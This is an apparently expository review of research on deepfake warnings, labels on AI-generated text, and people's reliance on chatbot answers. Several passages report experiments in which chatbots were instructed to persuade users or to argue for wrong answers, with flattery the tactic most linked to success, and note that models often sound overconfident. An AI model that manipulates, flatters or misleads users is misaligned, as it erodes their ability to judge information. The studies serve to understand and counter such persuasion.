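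Another experiment, with larger groups, gives more reason to worry about real videos. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed people in Britain short clips of the actor Tom Cruise. With no warning, 32.9% of those who saw a skilful deepfake among four real clips noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only real clips.

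A third group of 365 people were told beforehand that at least one of the five clips was fake, and then had to say which. Only 21.6% picked the deepfake alone, and nearly half picked more than one clip. Of those who picked just one, roughly 40% must have been right, twice the rate expected from guessing. The warning may have helped some people look more carefully, but more than three quarters of the group labelled at least one genuine clip as fake.

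### People who said the video was fake

The third experiment by Clark and Lewandowsky used a more trivial offence and newer technology. A fictional vegan influencer called Amelia Palmer appeared to confess to her followers that someone had seen her eating a burger. The researchers made the fabricated video with a generative AI program trained on three minutes of footage of an actor telling an unrelated story. The 223 British participants saw either this video or a real one with the same script, with or without a specific warning.

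People's average rating of whether Palmer had been eating a burger was 2.00 after the real video without a warning and 1.04 after the fabricated video with a warning. No group had an obscured confession, so calculating R requires an assumption about what people would otherwise have thought. If they would have answered "impossible to say", about half of the influence remained.

The false label did less harm this time. It lowered the average for the real video from 2.00 to 1.56, a difference that could be due to chance, and it seems to have changed hardly anyone's view of whether the video was fake. The harm a mistaken label does may depend on whether viewers find it believable.

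If warned viewers simply doubted the warning, those who accepted it should have relied less on the video. Clark and Lewandowsky separated out the warned viewers of the fabricated video who said afterwards that it was fake:

| Experiment | Viewers who said it was fake | Their guilt rating | Share who thought the person guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 0.87 | 53.8% |
| 2 (general or specific warning) | 47 | 0.43 | 44.7% |
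| 3 | 30 | 0.67 | 50.0% |

In the first experiment, these viewers gave the same average rating as the whole warned group. In the other two, their ratings were a little lower than the whole group's. In the second experiment, their R was about 0.3, so doubting the warning can explain only part of the remaining influence.

Some viewers who said that a video was fake may not have been sure, however, as these groups apparently included people who had answered only "maybe yes". By the same reasoning as for the tea advertisement, someone who is 70% sure that a confession is fabricated should still be influenced by it 30% as much as if it were certainly real. That happens to match the figure from the second experiment, but viewers weren't asked for a probability, and this explanation would fit the first experiment less well.

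In the three experiments, when these viewers explained why they called the videos fake, between 20% and 43% mentioned the warning, while between 62% and 80% mentioned something in the video itself, such as a visual defect. Many seem to have treated the warning as a suggestion to look for faults. If so, warnings may become less convincing as fabricated videos come to have fewer faults.

### Playing along with the story

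John Carter doesn't exist, so there is no fact about whether he took a bribe. Some participants may have known that the video of his confession was fake and still answered according to what happened in it, just as someone watching a crime film considers the murderer guilty even though the actor killed nobody.

Clark and Lewandowsky accept that this "nested fiction", with an invented man in an invented deepfake, may have confused people about what counted as evidence. They can't rule out that some of the deepfake's influence came from inattention to how the task worked. They point out that participants' written explanations discussed the evidence within the story, and that none showed uncertainty about its structure. But a person who was playing along with the story would probably write the same thing. Both warnings lowered guilt ratings considerably in the second experiment, so at least some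 participants must have paid attention to the difference between a real and a fabricated confession.

It is also unclear how much of the influence came from the confession being on video, because Clark and Lewandowsky didn't test the same confession as a written transcript. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed 22 studies and found inconclusive evidence that deepfakes are unusually persuasive. Many of the studies didn't compare deepfakes with text or another ordinary form of misinformation. Written stories can also continue to influence people who have been warned. Among readers of the minibus story, the false detail kept about 42% of its influence after a detailed warning and a retraction. The two experiments measured different things, but their figures don't suggest that a warning works less well for video than for text.

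### A fabricated witness

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, addressed the problem of small groups in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026). Their two experiments each had 1,250 British participants, with about 250 in each group. Everyone read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run accident, with statements from a witness, the victim's family and a local politician, Christian Whittaker, who complained about the state of the road. All groups except the control also watched a fabricated podcast clip in which a woman said she had seen Whittaker driving the car.

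Half of the viewers first read a warning that someone had flagged the clip as a deepfake, so what it showed was "likely to be false". This warning is more realistic than a flat statement that a video is fake, but it makes the results harder to judge, because viewers who believe it still have a reason to let the clip influence them a little.

The clip raised guilt ratings even with the warning, but by less than without it. The researchers also gave the woman either a British or an Indian accent. Earlier studies had found that listeners consider people with foreign accents less credible, so the researchers expected the Indian accent to weaken the accusation and make the warning more effective. Instead, the Indian-accented clip led to slightly higher guilt ratings, and the warning worked about equally well for both accents.

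Spearing and colleagues suggest that British listeners are better at hearing flaws in an artificial voice when the accent is familiar. Among unwarned viewers, those who thought the clip more likely to be fake also tended to think Whittaker less likely to be guilty, and the correlation was stronger for the British-accented clip (−0.24) than for the Indian-accented one (−0.10). The explanation is tentative because the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the surprising result.

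In the second experiment, a voiceover before the clip introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with convictions for fraud. The unfavourable introduction and the warning each lowered guilt ratings. The warning had less effect when viewers had heard about the fraud, accounting for about 1% of the variation in guilt ratings, compared with about 6% when the witness was introduced as a doctor. Together, the warning and the unfavourable introduction removed only about half of the influence that the doctor's accusation had without a warning.

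One likely reason for the smaller difference is that the fraudster had persuaded people less to begin with, so there was less of an effect for the warning to reduce. The two reasons for doubt also overlap. If the clip is fabricated, the woman never accused Whittaker, so her record should matter only to viewers who think the clip may be genuine.

Although the warning didn't mention the voiceover, warned viewers also found it less reliable than unwarned viewers did, especially when it praised the witness. That may be sensible if they thought whoever faked the clip also wrote the voiceover. But a careless viewer could be just as suspicious of an accurate news report that includes a fake clip.

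These experiments make it much less likely that the earlier result was an accident of small samples. Viewers may still have been playing along, because Whittaker is as fictional as Carter. They also had no other suspect, and so no alternative explanation equivalent to the hockey players on the minibus. Spearing and colleagues think that people may have kept using the accusation to explain the crime for this reason. An experiment in which the police arrest another driver would test this.

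### Reputations

Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, ran experiments in the United States and the Netherlands with fabricated videos of Nancy Pelosi, a Democratic congresswoman, and Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that more than 3,000 adults took part in three surveys over about a week in 2021. They watched either a genuine speech or a fabricated one, in which Pelosi sympathised with the people who had stormed the Capitol or Buma attacked immigrants.

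Viewers found the fabricated speeches much less believable than the genuine ones, but still thought worse of the politicians. Opinions fell most among people who had liked the politicians before. The videos didn't change people's wider political views. For example, Americans who saw the Pelosi video didn't become more sympathetic to the riot. Seeing that video twice hurt Pelosi's reputation more than seeing it once, but didn't make the speech more believable.

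Before watching, some viewers also got a warning with tips on spotting false news, but it had almost no measurable effect. Others read a point-by-point fact-check straight after the video. The fact-check made them believe the video even less, but their opinion of the politician didn't recover.

A fact-check may correct a conclusion more easily than a feeling. A viewer who decides that Pelosi never said those words may still dislike her if the dislike did not depend on believing she had. Similarly, the mock jurors set aside invalid testimony when judging guilt but not when judging character.

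A less surprising explanation also fits the averages. Most viewers may have dismissed the speech and kept their opinion of the politician, while a minority believed it and thought much worse of her. The fabricated speech may also have looked more harmful than it was, because the comparison group had watched a genuine speech that may have improved their opinion of her.

In an earlier Dutch experiment, only 8 of the 140 people who watched a different fabricated video of Buma expressed doubts about it, according to NL Times. The 140 viewers liked him less than people who had watched the original did, but the two groups had almost the same opinion of his party. Together, the two studies suggest that making a fabrication less believable may not stop it from harming the person in it.

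Clark and Lewandowsky think that regulators should consider removing or banning deepfakes, because labels don't prevent all of the harm. How much the remaining harm matters to a politician depends partly on timing. In the experiments by Hameleers and colleagues, most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, even without an effective correction. That would be soon enough for a politician halfway through a term, but not for a candidate shown giving a fabricated speech the night before the vote.

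## Warnings and labels on AI text and conversation

Many viewers who called a fabricated confession fake had spotted a visual defect in it. Text gives readers fewer such clues. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, describe a study by Heppell and colleagues in which people were only 59% accurate at detecting AI-generated misinformation about the war in Ukraine. Readers of AI text therefore depend largely on warnings and labels.

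A notice can state that an AI wrote the text, that AI makes mistakes, or that someone may have set the AI to persuade the reader. Only the last two are reasons to doubt what the text claims. Two recent studies of political persuasion, one using a label and the other a warning about persuasion, seem at first to contradict each other.

### A label with no effect

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, asked 1,601 Americans to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of four policy proposals, such as paying salaries to college athletes. Everyone then read a message of about 100 words in favour of the proposal and rated their agreement again. The language model GPT-4o had written the messages in June 2024, using statistics and quotations from experts, and the researchers had corrected its factual errors.

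A third of the participants, roughly, learned that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy". Others learned that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest learned nothing about the author. The averages were:

| Label | Rise in support | Rated accuracy (0–100) | Willingness to share (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 | 64.8 | 45.7 |
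| None | 9.35 | 63.9 | 45.6 |

After adjusting for people's earlier opinions, support rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). If the whole rise in support came from the message, R was about 1, with an interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2. Support also did not rise reliably less with the AI label than with the human label (a difference of 1.04 points, interval −0.80 to 2.89).

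Disbelief in the label can't explain much of this. Gallegos and colleagues counted 94.6% of the people given the AI label as believing it, although this included people who hadn't wondered who the author was. When the researchers excluded those who failed this check, the AI label did 1.82 points worse than the human label, a difference just short of statistical significance, and no differently from no label. Older people responded about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one.

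A label also can't add much for readers who already suspect that an AI wrote the message. Among those who saw no label, 31% thought an AI had written it and 39% thought a person had.

The label should not necessarily have reduced the effect, because it didn't tell readers that the message was unreliable, and the word "expert" suggested the opposite. The messages consisted mostly of facts that were accurate after editing, and a statistic about college sports revenue is as good a reason to pay athletes whether a person or a program looked it up. A sensible reader might therefore show an R close to 1. The experiment doesn't show how a plainer label, such as "written by AI", would change the effect of a message full of errors.

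### A warning about persuasion

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that gave people a reason to be suspicious of a chatbot. Their preprint, not yet peer reviewed, reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Participants gave their opinion on a political issue before and after a conversation of at least three exchanges with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Before the conversation, some read a general warning that language models can "have motives beyond just providing accurate information", that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present one side of an issue.

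In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers averaged five answers, including a choice between giving $100 to a group that fights gentrification or to one that promotes zoning reform. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 issues, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. Some of these people read both the general warning and a specific one, which told them that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them and in which direction.

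| Experiment and warning | Reduction in opinion change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, general warning | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| Fifteen issues, general warning | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| Fifteen issues, general and specific warning | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |

Telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference, perhaps because this becomes obvious after a message or two. Orchinik and Rand combined all the results and estimated that the warnings reduced opinion change by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%), and that the general warning alone reduced it by 45.9%.

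### A quarter or a half?

The same results show a smaller effect when measured in points. The pooled reduction was 2.06 points (interval 0.73 to 3.40), while people who received no warning moved by 8.42 points on average. Dividing the first by the second gives a reduction of 24%, half the headline figure.

The two figures differ because the averaging was done at a different stage in each. Orchinik and Rand first divided the warning's effect by the unwarned group's change in opinion, separately for each warning on each issue and, in the housing experiment, for each style of argument. They then averaged the 32 resulting percentages, giving more weight to the more precise ones. They chose this method because the chatbots changed opinions much more on some issues than on others, so a two-point reduction could be most of the effect on one issue and a small part of it on another.

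Dividing the pooled warning effect of 2.06 by the average change of 8.42 probably gives too low a figure, because the two averages may weight the experiments differently. The housing experiment was larger and averaged several answers, so it measured the warning's effect more precisely. Judging by the intervals in the table, it would get about nine times the weight of the general warning in the other experiment, which is why the pooled effect is so close to the housing experiment's 1.81. The changes behind the 8.42 varied so much that its interval runs from 0.50 to 16.34, and averages of such scattered values usually weight them more equally.

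In an invented example, unwarned people move 4 points on housing and 14 on the other issues, and a warning halves these changes to 2 and 7. The average reduction is 2.5 points if housing gets nine times the weight of the other issues. The average unwarned change is 9 points if the two get equal weight. Dividing 2.5 by 9 gives 28%, although the warning halved the change in each experiment.

Averaging percentages has the opposite weakness. The second experiment divided its participants among 15 issues and three conditions, leaving only about 27 people in each group, so chance could easily make an unwarned group move unusually far. When that happens, the warning looks more effective on that issue. The percentage also gets more weight in the average because it looks more precise, since the same error in points is a smaller share of a larger number.

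Suppose a warning reduces a change of 10 points to 7, or by 30%. On two issues the warned groups move 7 points, but by chance one unwarned group moves 14 points and the other 6. The warning then appears to reduce the change by 50% on the first issue and increase it by 17% on the second. If all four averages are equally precise in points, the usual formula gives the first issue about ten times as much weight, so the pooled reduction is 44% rather than the true 30%. The large groups in the housing experiment would limit this distortion in the real analysis, though it is hard to know by how much. The true reduction seems likely to be between a quarter and a half.

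The denominator, the overall change of 8.42 points, may also overstate persuasion. The chatbot always argued against the participant's existing opinion, except when the participant started near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, and in this experiment that shift would count as persuasion even if the conversation had no effect. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that the overall change is not a clean measure of persuasion. If 2 of the 8.42 points were drift of this kind, the chatbots persuaded people by 6.42 points, and dividing by that figure would give a reduction of 32%.

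This doesn't affect the comparison between warned and unwarned people, since both groups would drift. But no group answered twice without a conversation, so R can't be calculated in its strict form. In the second experiment, more people dropped out after a warning (10.3% with the general warning and 11.6% with the specific one) than without one (7.9%), although the differences could be due to chance. Someone who has just read that chatbots manipulate people may also report less change because she thinks the researchers expect it.

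### Why the results differ

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the conflict between the two studies. A one-quarter reduction in the study by Gallegos and colleagues would have been about 2.3 points, which is outside their interval.

The most likely explanation is that the two notices gave people different information. A chatbot instructed to argue for a position is an advocate, so its opinion is worth very little. A reader who knows only that an AI wrote a message can't tell whether it is advocacy, because an AI can also write a fair summary.

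Other differences between the studies could have made the warning more effective, however. Gallegos and colleagues chose little-discussed policies, so their readers had few objections ready. Most of the people Orchinik and Rand warned already disagreed with what the chatbot was about to argue, and research on forewarning suggests that a warning helps most when people have a reason and a chance to think of objections. A conversation also lets people raise those objections. The studies used different models too, and people's ideas about AI may have changed in the two years between them. Someone would have to test both notices on the same message to find out how much each difference matters.

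### Trust in AI and discernment

Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly lower people's general trust in generative AI. Trust fell by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69. They take this as a sign that the warning protected people against political persuasion without making them generally suspicious of AI.

The result is reassuring, but the experiments didn't measure discernment, because every chatbot in them was trying to persuade. Measuring it would require some people to talk to a chatbot giving sound or balanced information, to see whether the warning made them resist that too. The issues also had reasonable arguments on both sides, so, as in the older forewarning studies, resisting the message didn't necessarily mean judging it better. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether warnings preserve the benefits of accurate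 AI.

General trust is also a poor guide here because it can change independently of how much a particular text influences people. In the 2025 experiments by Spearing and colleagues, a passage about the weaknesses of AI clearly lowered trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the influence of the misleading article that followed.

### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

The article in those experiments argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote most of the article. Participants then rated how much they agreed with seven statements about the theory. A control group read an article about a radio host in the first experiment and a few neutral sentences about economics in the second.

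Whether the article carried a human author's name or ChatGPT's made no reliable difference, as with the policy messages. In the first experiment, with 603 Americans, one group read ChatGPT's own disclaimer just after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Another group read a 174-word explanation of why AI text can be biased or false before they read the article. Neither notice significantly reduced the article's influence.

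The second experiment had 620 participants and used an article full of invented experts and statistics. The warning before the article was longer, at 301 words. It explained that AI can make up evidence, including quotations and studies, and that people can use it to mislead others on purpose. After the article, some participants also read a 77-word correction. It summarised the main criticisms of the theory and stated that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading.

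We can estimate R from the published test statistics because, when the groups are about the same size, the difference between two averages is proportional to the square root of the F statistic.

| What participants received | R |
|---|---|
| Short disclaimer after the article (first experiment) | 0.90 |
| 174-word warning before it (first experiment) | 0.89 |
| 301-word warning before it (second experiment) | 0.70 |
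| Correction after it (second experiment) | 0.57 |
| 301-word warning and correction (second experiment) | 0.24 |

These figures are rough because each group had only about 100 people. The disclaimer may have removed up to half of the article's influence, or it may have increased it. The correction alone reduced the influence, though not reliably more than the long warning did, and combining them worked better than using either alone. Spearing and colleagues describe the combination as eliminating the influence, because the remaining difference from the control group could have been due to chance. Their best estimate is that about a quarter of the influence remained, and the data are compatible with as much as half remaining.

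In their later paper on deepfakes, Spearing and colleagues say this result showed that a warning that AI can make errors was not enough by itself but improved a later correction. That is true of the 301-word passage, but they never combined a correction with the short disclaimer that chatbot users see.

One explanation is that readers who distrust a source still can't tell what is wrong with its argument. Few people know enough about tax policy to refute a confident article about it. The correction supplied the missing criticisms, and the warning may have made readers more willing to accept them by explaining how the errors could have arisen. If so, a warning would help most on subjects that people know moderately well, where they could find flaws but might not look for them without a warning. The tenant knows her chatbot makes mistakes, but she would need to know something about deposits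 to suspect that the statute number is wrong.

Other tests of general warnings about AI have also been discouraging. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on "hallucinations", the plausible but false statements language models sometimes produce, and find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they cover. In one study, medical students took a chatbot's diagnostic advice just as often when they saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In an experiment described by Spearing and colleagues, a warning about misleading AI content made Democrats doubt only a story that suited their politics, and Republicans only one that didn't suit theirs.

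Blanchard and colleagues separate three steps that such studies often treat as one: suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it, and deciding whether to rely on it. Each step can fail even if the one before it succeeds. For example, a tenant could distrust a legal answer but not have time to look up the statute, or could look it up and misunderstand it. Most studies measure only whether people relied on the answer, so when a warning has no effect, it is hard to know whether people weren't suspicious or were suspicious but couldn't find the mistake.

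More detailed information seems to help more. Blanchard and colleagues report that Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of the kinds of cases in which an AI system tended to fail. In all three tasks tested, people became better at catching the system's errors and judging when to rely on it. People can use such descriptions to decide which answers to check, which they can't do with a general disclaimer. There is little research of this kind so far, and a company would need to know where its system fails before it could write such descriptions.

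### When a label lowers belief in the truth

Labels can do harm by causing general scepticism, which extends to true information. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported that people were more sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them, because they assumed that AI had written them entirely.

In a 2024 experiment by researchers in China, 433 people each rated eight short health posts from 1 ("not at all reliable") to 5 ("extremely reliable"). GPT-4 had written all the posts in the style of the social media site Weibo. Four were accurate, and four repeated rumours that an official fact-checking site had debunked. A program randomly chose which posts carried a red notice at the top, "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

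The notice lowered the ratings of accurate posts by about 0.2 points and raised those of false posts, so discernment got worse. The published coefficients seem to imply that ratings of false posts rose by about 0.7 points, which would be a remarkably large effect for one line of text.

The researchers suggest that people see machines as objective, which helps a false post that sounds factual, but also as cold and lacking in expertise, which hurts a careful explanation. This account fits the results, but they arrived at it afterwards. They had predicted the opposite, that the notice would lower belief in false posts and raise it in true ones. People with more negative views of AI marked accurate posts down further when they saw the notice. Those views weakened the boost to false posts about food safety, but made no clear difference for posts about preventing disease.

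A simpler possibility is that the notice made people less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had used a pilot test to select accurate posts that people found credible and false ones that they found doubtful. Someone who becomes unsure will move both ratings towards the middle of the scale, which looks like believing accurate posts less and false ones more. The researchers didn't ask people how confident they were, so the experiment can't test this.

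Eight posts on two health topics are also a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and the researchers think the result may reflect more favourable attitudes to AI in China. Gallegos and colleagues found no sign that their label changed how accurate people thought a message was, but they tested only accurate messages. For now, the Chinese result is a reason not to assume that labelling false content helps, or even that it is harmless.

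### The European disclosure duty

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires deepfakes to be disclosed. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to make AI-generated content identifiable. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026.

Article 50 requires a label. A notice can satisfy it by telling readers that they are talking to a machine, without mentioning that the machine makes mistakes or that somebody has instructed it to sell them something. The experiments by Gallegos and colleagues and by the Chinese researchers are therefore better guides to the label's likely effects than the one by Orchinik and Rand, whose warning contained information that the law doesn't require.

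A label may be worth having even if it doesn't change how persuasive a text is. Gallegos and colleagues point out that it can help people decide what to read, or limit the spread of AI-generated material. People may also have a right to know whether they are writing to a person. But lawmakers who expect the label to make readers think critically have little evidence that it does.

Telling customers that a machine may be wrong doesn't necessarily protect a company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from this case, and from cases in which lawyers cited invented judgments, that responsibility depends on how organisations and professionals check AI output, not just on whether they disclosed that it could be wrong.

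### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

People who use a chatbot every day can also learn how reliable it is from its mistakes, without any warning. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people do this. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which was in fact the language model GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer.

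In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. After each one, the students gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the student, on a question the student had felt unsure about. All the students had also received a general warning that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically.

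The students learned from the mistakes. In the fifth conversation, 95% accepted the adviser's answer when it had always been right, 80% when its record was mixed, and 61% when it had always been wrong. But 61% is high for an adviser that had been wrong all four times. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure the students were.

An adviser with such a record deserves little trust. If a student initially considers every accuracy rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, then after four errors she should give the adviser's next answer a 1 in 6 chance of being right. If that question has two possible answers and the adviser disagrees with her, she has a reason to keep her own answer. This group had only 37 students, so the true figure could well be anywhere from 45% to 77%, but none of them had any evidence that they should follow the adviser.

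These students had noticed the errors. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often the adviser had been wrong at 5.6, compared with 3.0 for the adviser that had always been right, and they rated it as much less reliable. They were less able to tell why it had been wrong, and thought it about equally likely that it had made honest mistakes (5.7) and that somebody had told it to argue for wrong answers (5.9). The difference matters when deciding what to do next, because an adviser that makes honest mistakes may be right about an easier question, while one told to mislead may be most convincing when it is wrong.

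In the later experiments, this learning depended on feedback. In Jones and colleagues' summary figures, people who learned the correct answers followed a consistently helpful adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, so being wrong did not make people follow an adviser less. The 21% is much lower than the 61% in the first experiment, perhaps partly because two of the later experiments ended with a question people felt sure about, and people were harder to persuade when they were confident.

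Conversation seems to have made the advice harder to resist. People more often followed advisers that argued their case than advisers that only stated an answer, and they followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%). A good record also helped AI advisers more than human ones. Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to success, though flattery may not have caused the success. Arguing for the truth usually didn't help an adviser; it helped only when people were already confident of their first answer.

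Feedback gave these students evidence about this adviser on this kind of question, which a disclaimer doesn't provide. Most people who consult a chatbot don't get feedback so quickly, if at all. The tenant won't find out whether the statute covers her deposit until after she has sent the letter, and if her landlord ignores it, she still won't know whether the chatbot was wrong about the law.

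## Changing the AI output instead of warning the reader

The tenant can't easily work out how much to discount a polished answer, but the company that runs her chatbot can change how it presents its answers. This could spare her having to make the correction herself, as anonymous marking or redrawing a graph with its axis starting at zero does for other readers. The company could shorten the answers, link them to sources, or include an estimate of how likely each answer is to be wrong.

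Like a useful warning, a useful change to the AI output makes people more discerning, not just more sceptical. Researchers who study AI advice call this appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following advice when it is wrong.

### Longer answers and explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Each person judged 40 answers to exam or trivia questions. When the answers came with the models' ordinary explanations, people consistently overestimated the answers' accuracy.

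People were also bad at telling which answers were right. The chance that they rated a right answer above a wrong one was about 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5. The researchers could see the probability that each model assigned to its own answer, which its text doesn't show. Ranking the answers by that probability raised the figure to between 0.75 and 0.78. So the probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations didn't include it.

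In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest responses, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People grew more confident in the answer with each increase in length, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their score for telling them apart was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest responses.

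The extra sentences gave reasons that someone who knew the subject could have checked, so length isn't purely a matter of presentation here. Most of these readers didn't know enough to check them. When they chose a different answer from the model's on the exam questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether explanations change what people do. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with an answer from an invented assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The share of people whose final answer matched Theta's was:

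| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong, because the researchers had picked questions with surprising answers that fewer than half the people in a pilot test got right. Adding an explanation made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. It also made them less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of people wrote a follow-up question if they had no explanation, but only 28% did if they had one. This is a loss because a follow-up question is one way to discover a mistake.

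### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources worked better than explanations. On their own, they raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without helping readers judge it.

However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't use them and about 20% when there were no links. More careful people may have been more likely to click, which could explain some of the difference. People also spent longer on a question when they clicked, an average of 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1 when they didn't.

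All of Theta's links led to real, relevant pages with mostly accurate information. AI systems sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support their answers. Such links could do harm, because several participants said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. When Theta was wrong, sources also raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

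Whether to give sources alone or add an explanation depends on how often the assistant is right. If Theta is right half the time, as in the experiment, people answer 53% of questions correctly with sources alone and 52% with both. If it were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would answer 69% correctly with sources alone and 74% with both. The two options lead to equally accurate answers when Theta is right about 57% of the time. Most assistants do better than that on ordinary questions, which favours keeping the explanation. But people might treat a more reliable assistant differently, and sources alone may still be the better choice where a mistake would be very serious.

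Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People agreed with the wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers found these contradictions in the model's output rather than assigning them at random, so those three answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

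Nobody should put contradictions into an answer on purpose. But if a company uses a second program to tidy up drafts, that program might remove a contradiction and leave the mistake that caused it, which would make the answer more convincing without making it more accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them for the reader, though they haven't tested this.

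### Stated uncertainty

An AI's answer can also include a hedge, a phrase that expresses doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers contained a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), the experiment showed that this kind of hedge made people rely less on wrong answers, and that an impersonal version was less effective.

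People respond strongly to the exact wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues measured how often people would rely on an answer introduced by different phrases. People would rely on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". Every percentage listed is a multiple of four, so each probably comes from only about 25 judgements. Small differences between phrases therefore mean little, but the differences between these three are large.

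Such sensitivity is useful only if the wording matches how likely the answer is to be right. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes earlier research which found that models answering in English are less accurate when they express certainty. One cause may be that companies train models on people's preferences, and people prefer answers that sound certain. A mild hedge can mislead too. In a word-guessing game run by Xu and colleagues (2025), people trusted an assistant most when it expressed medium uncertainty, whether or not it was right.

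Steyvers and colleagues tested what happens when an explanation's wording matches the probability the model assigned to its answer. In their second set of experiments, each explanation was worded to present the model as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of that probability. People were more confident in an answer when the wording expressed more certainty. The researchers then kept only the judgements where the wording matched the probability. In these judgements, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they told right answers from wrong ones better than people who had read the ordinary explanations.

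This was a simulation, so nobody used an assistant with well-matched hedges. People's own answers also didn't improve in the simulation. A reader who learns that the answer to a physics question is doubtful still doesn't know the right one. The hedge would be more useful to the tenant, who could look up the statute or ask a housing adviser before sending her letter.

It can also be difficult to find out how uncertain a model is. Companies can ask the model for a percentage, but *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cautions that the reply may be a figure of speech the model has learned. It adds that people may trust a precise number too much even when such numbers are accurate on average, and that accuracy in one field may not carry over to a specialised one. For example, a chatbot's "80%" could be reliable for trivia but badly wrong for tenancy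 law.

### Showing which part is uncertain

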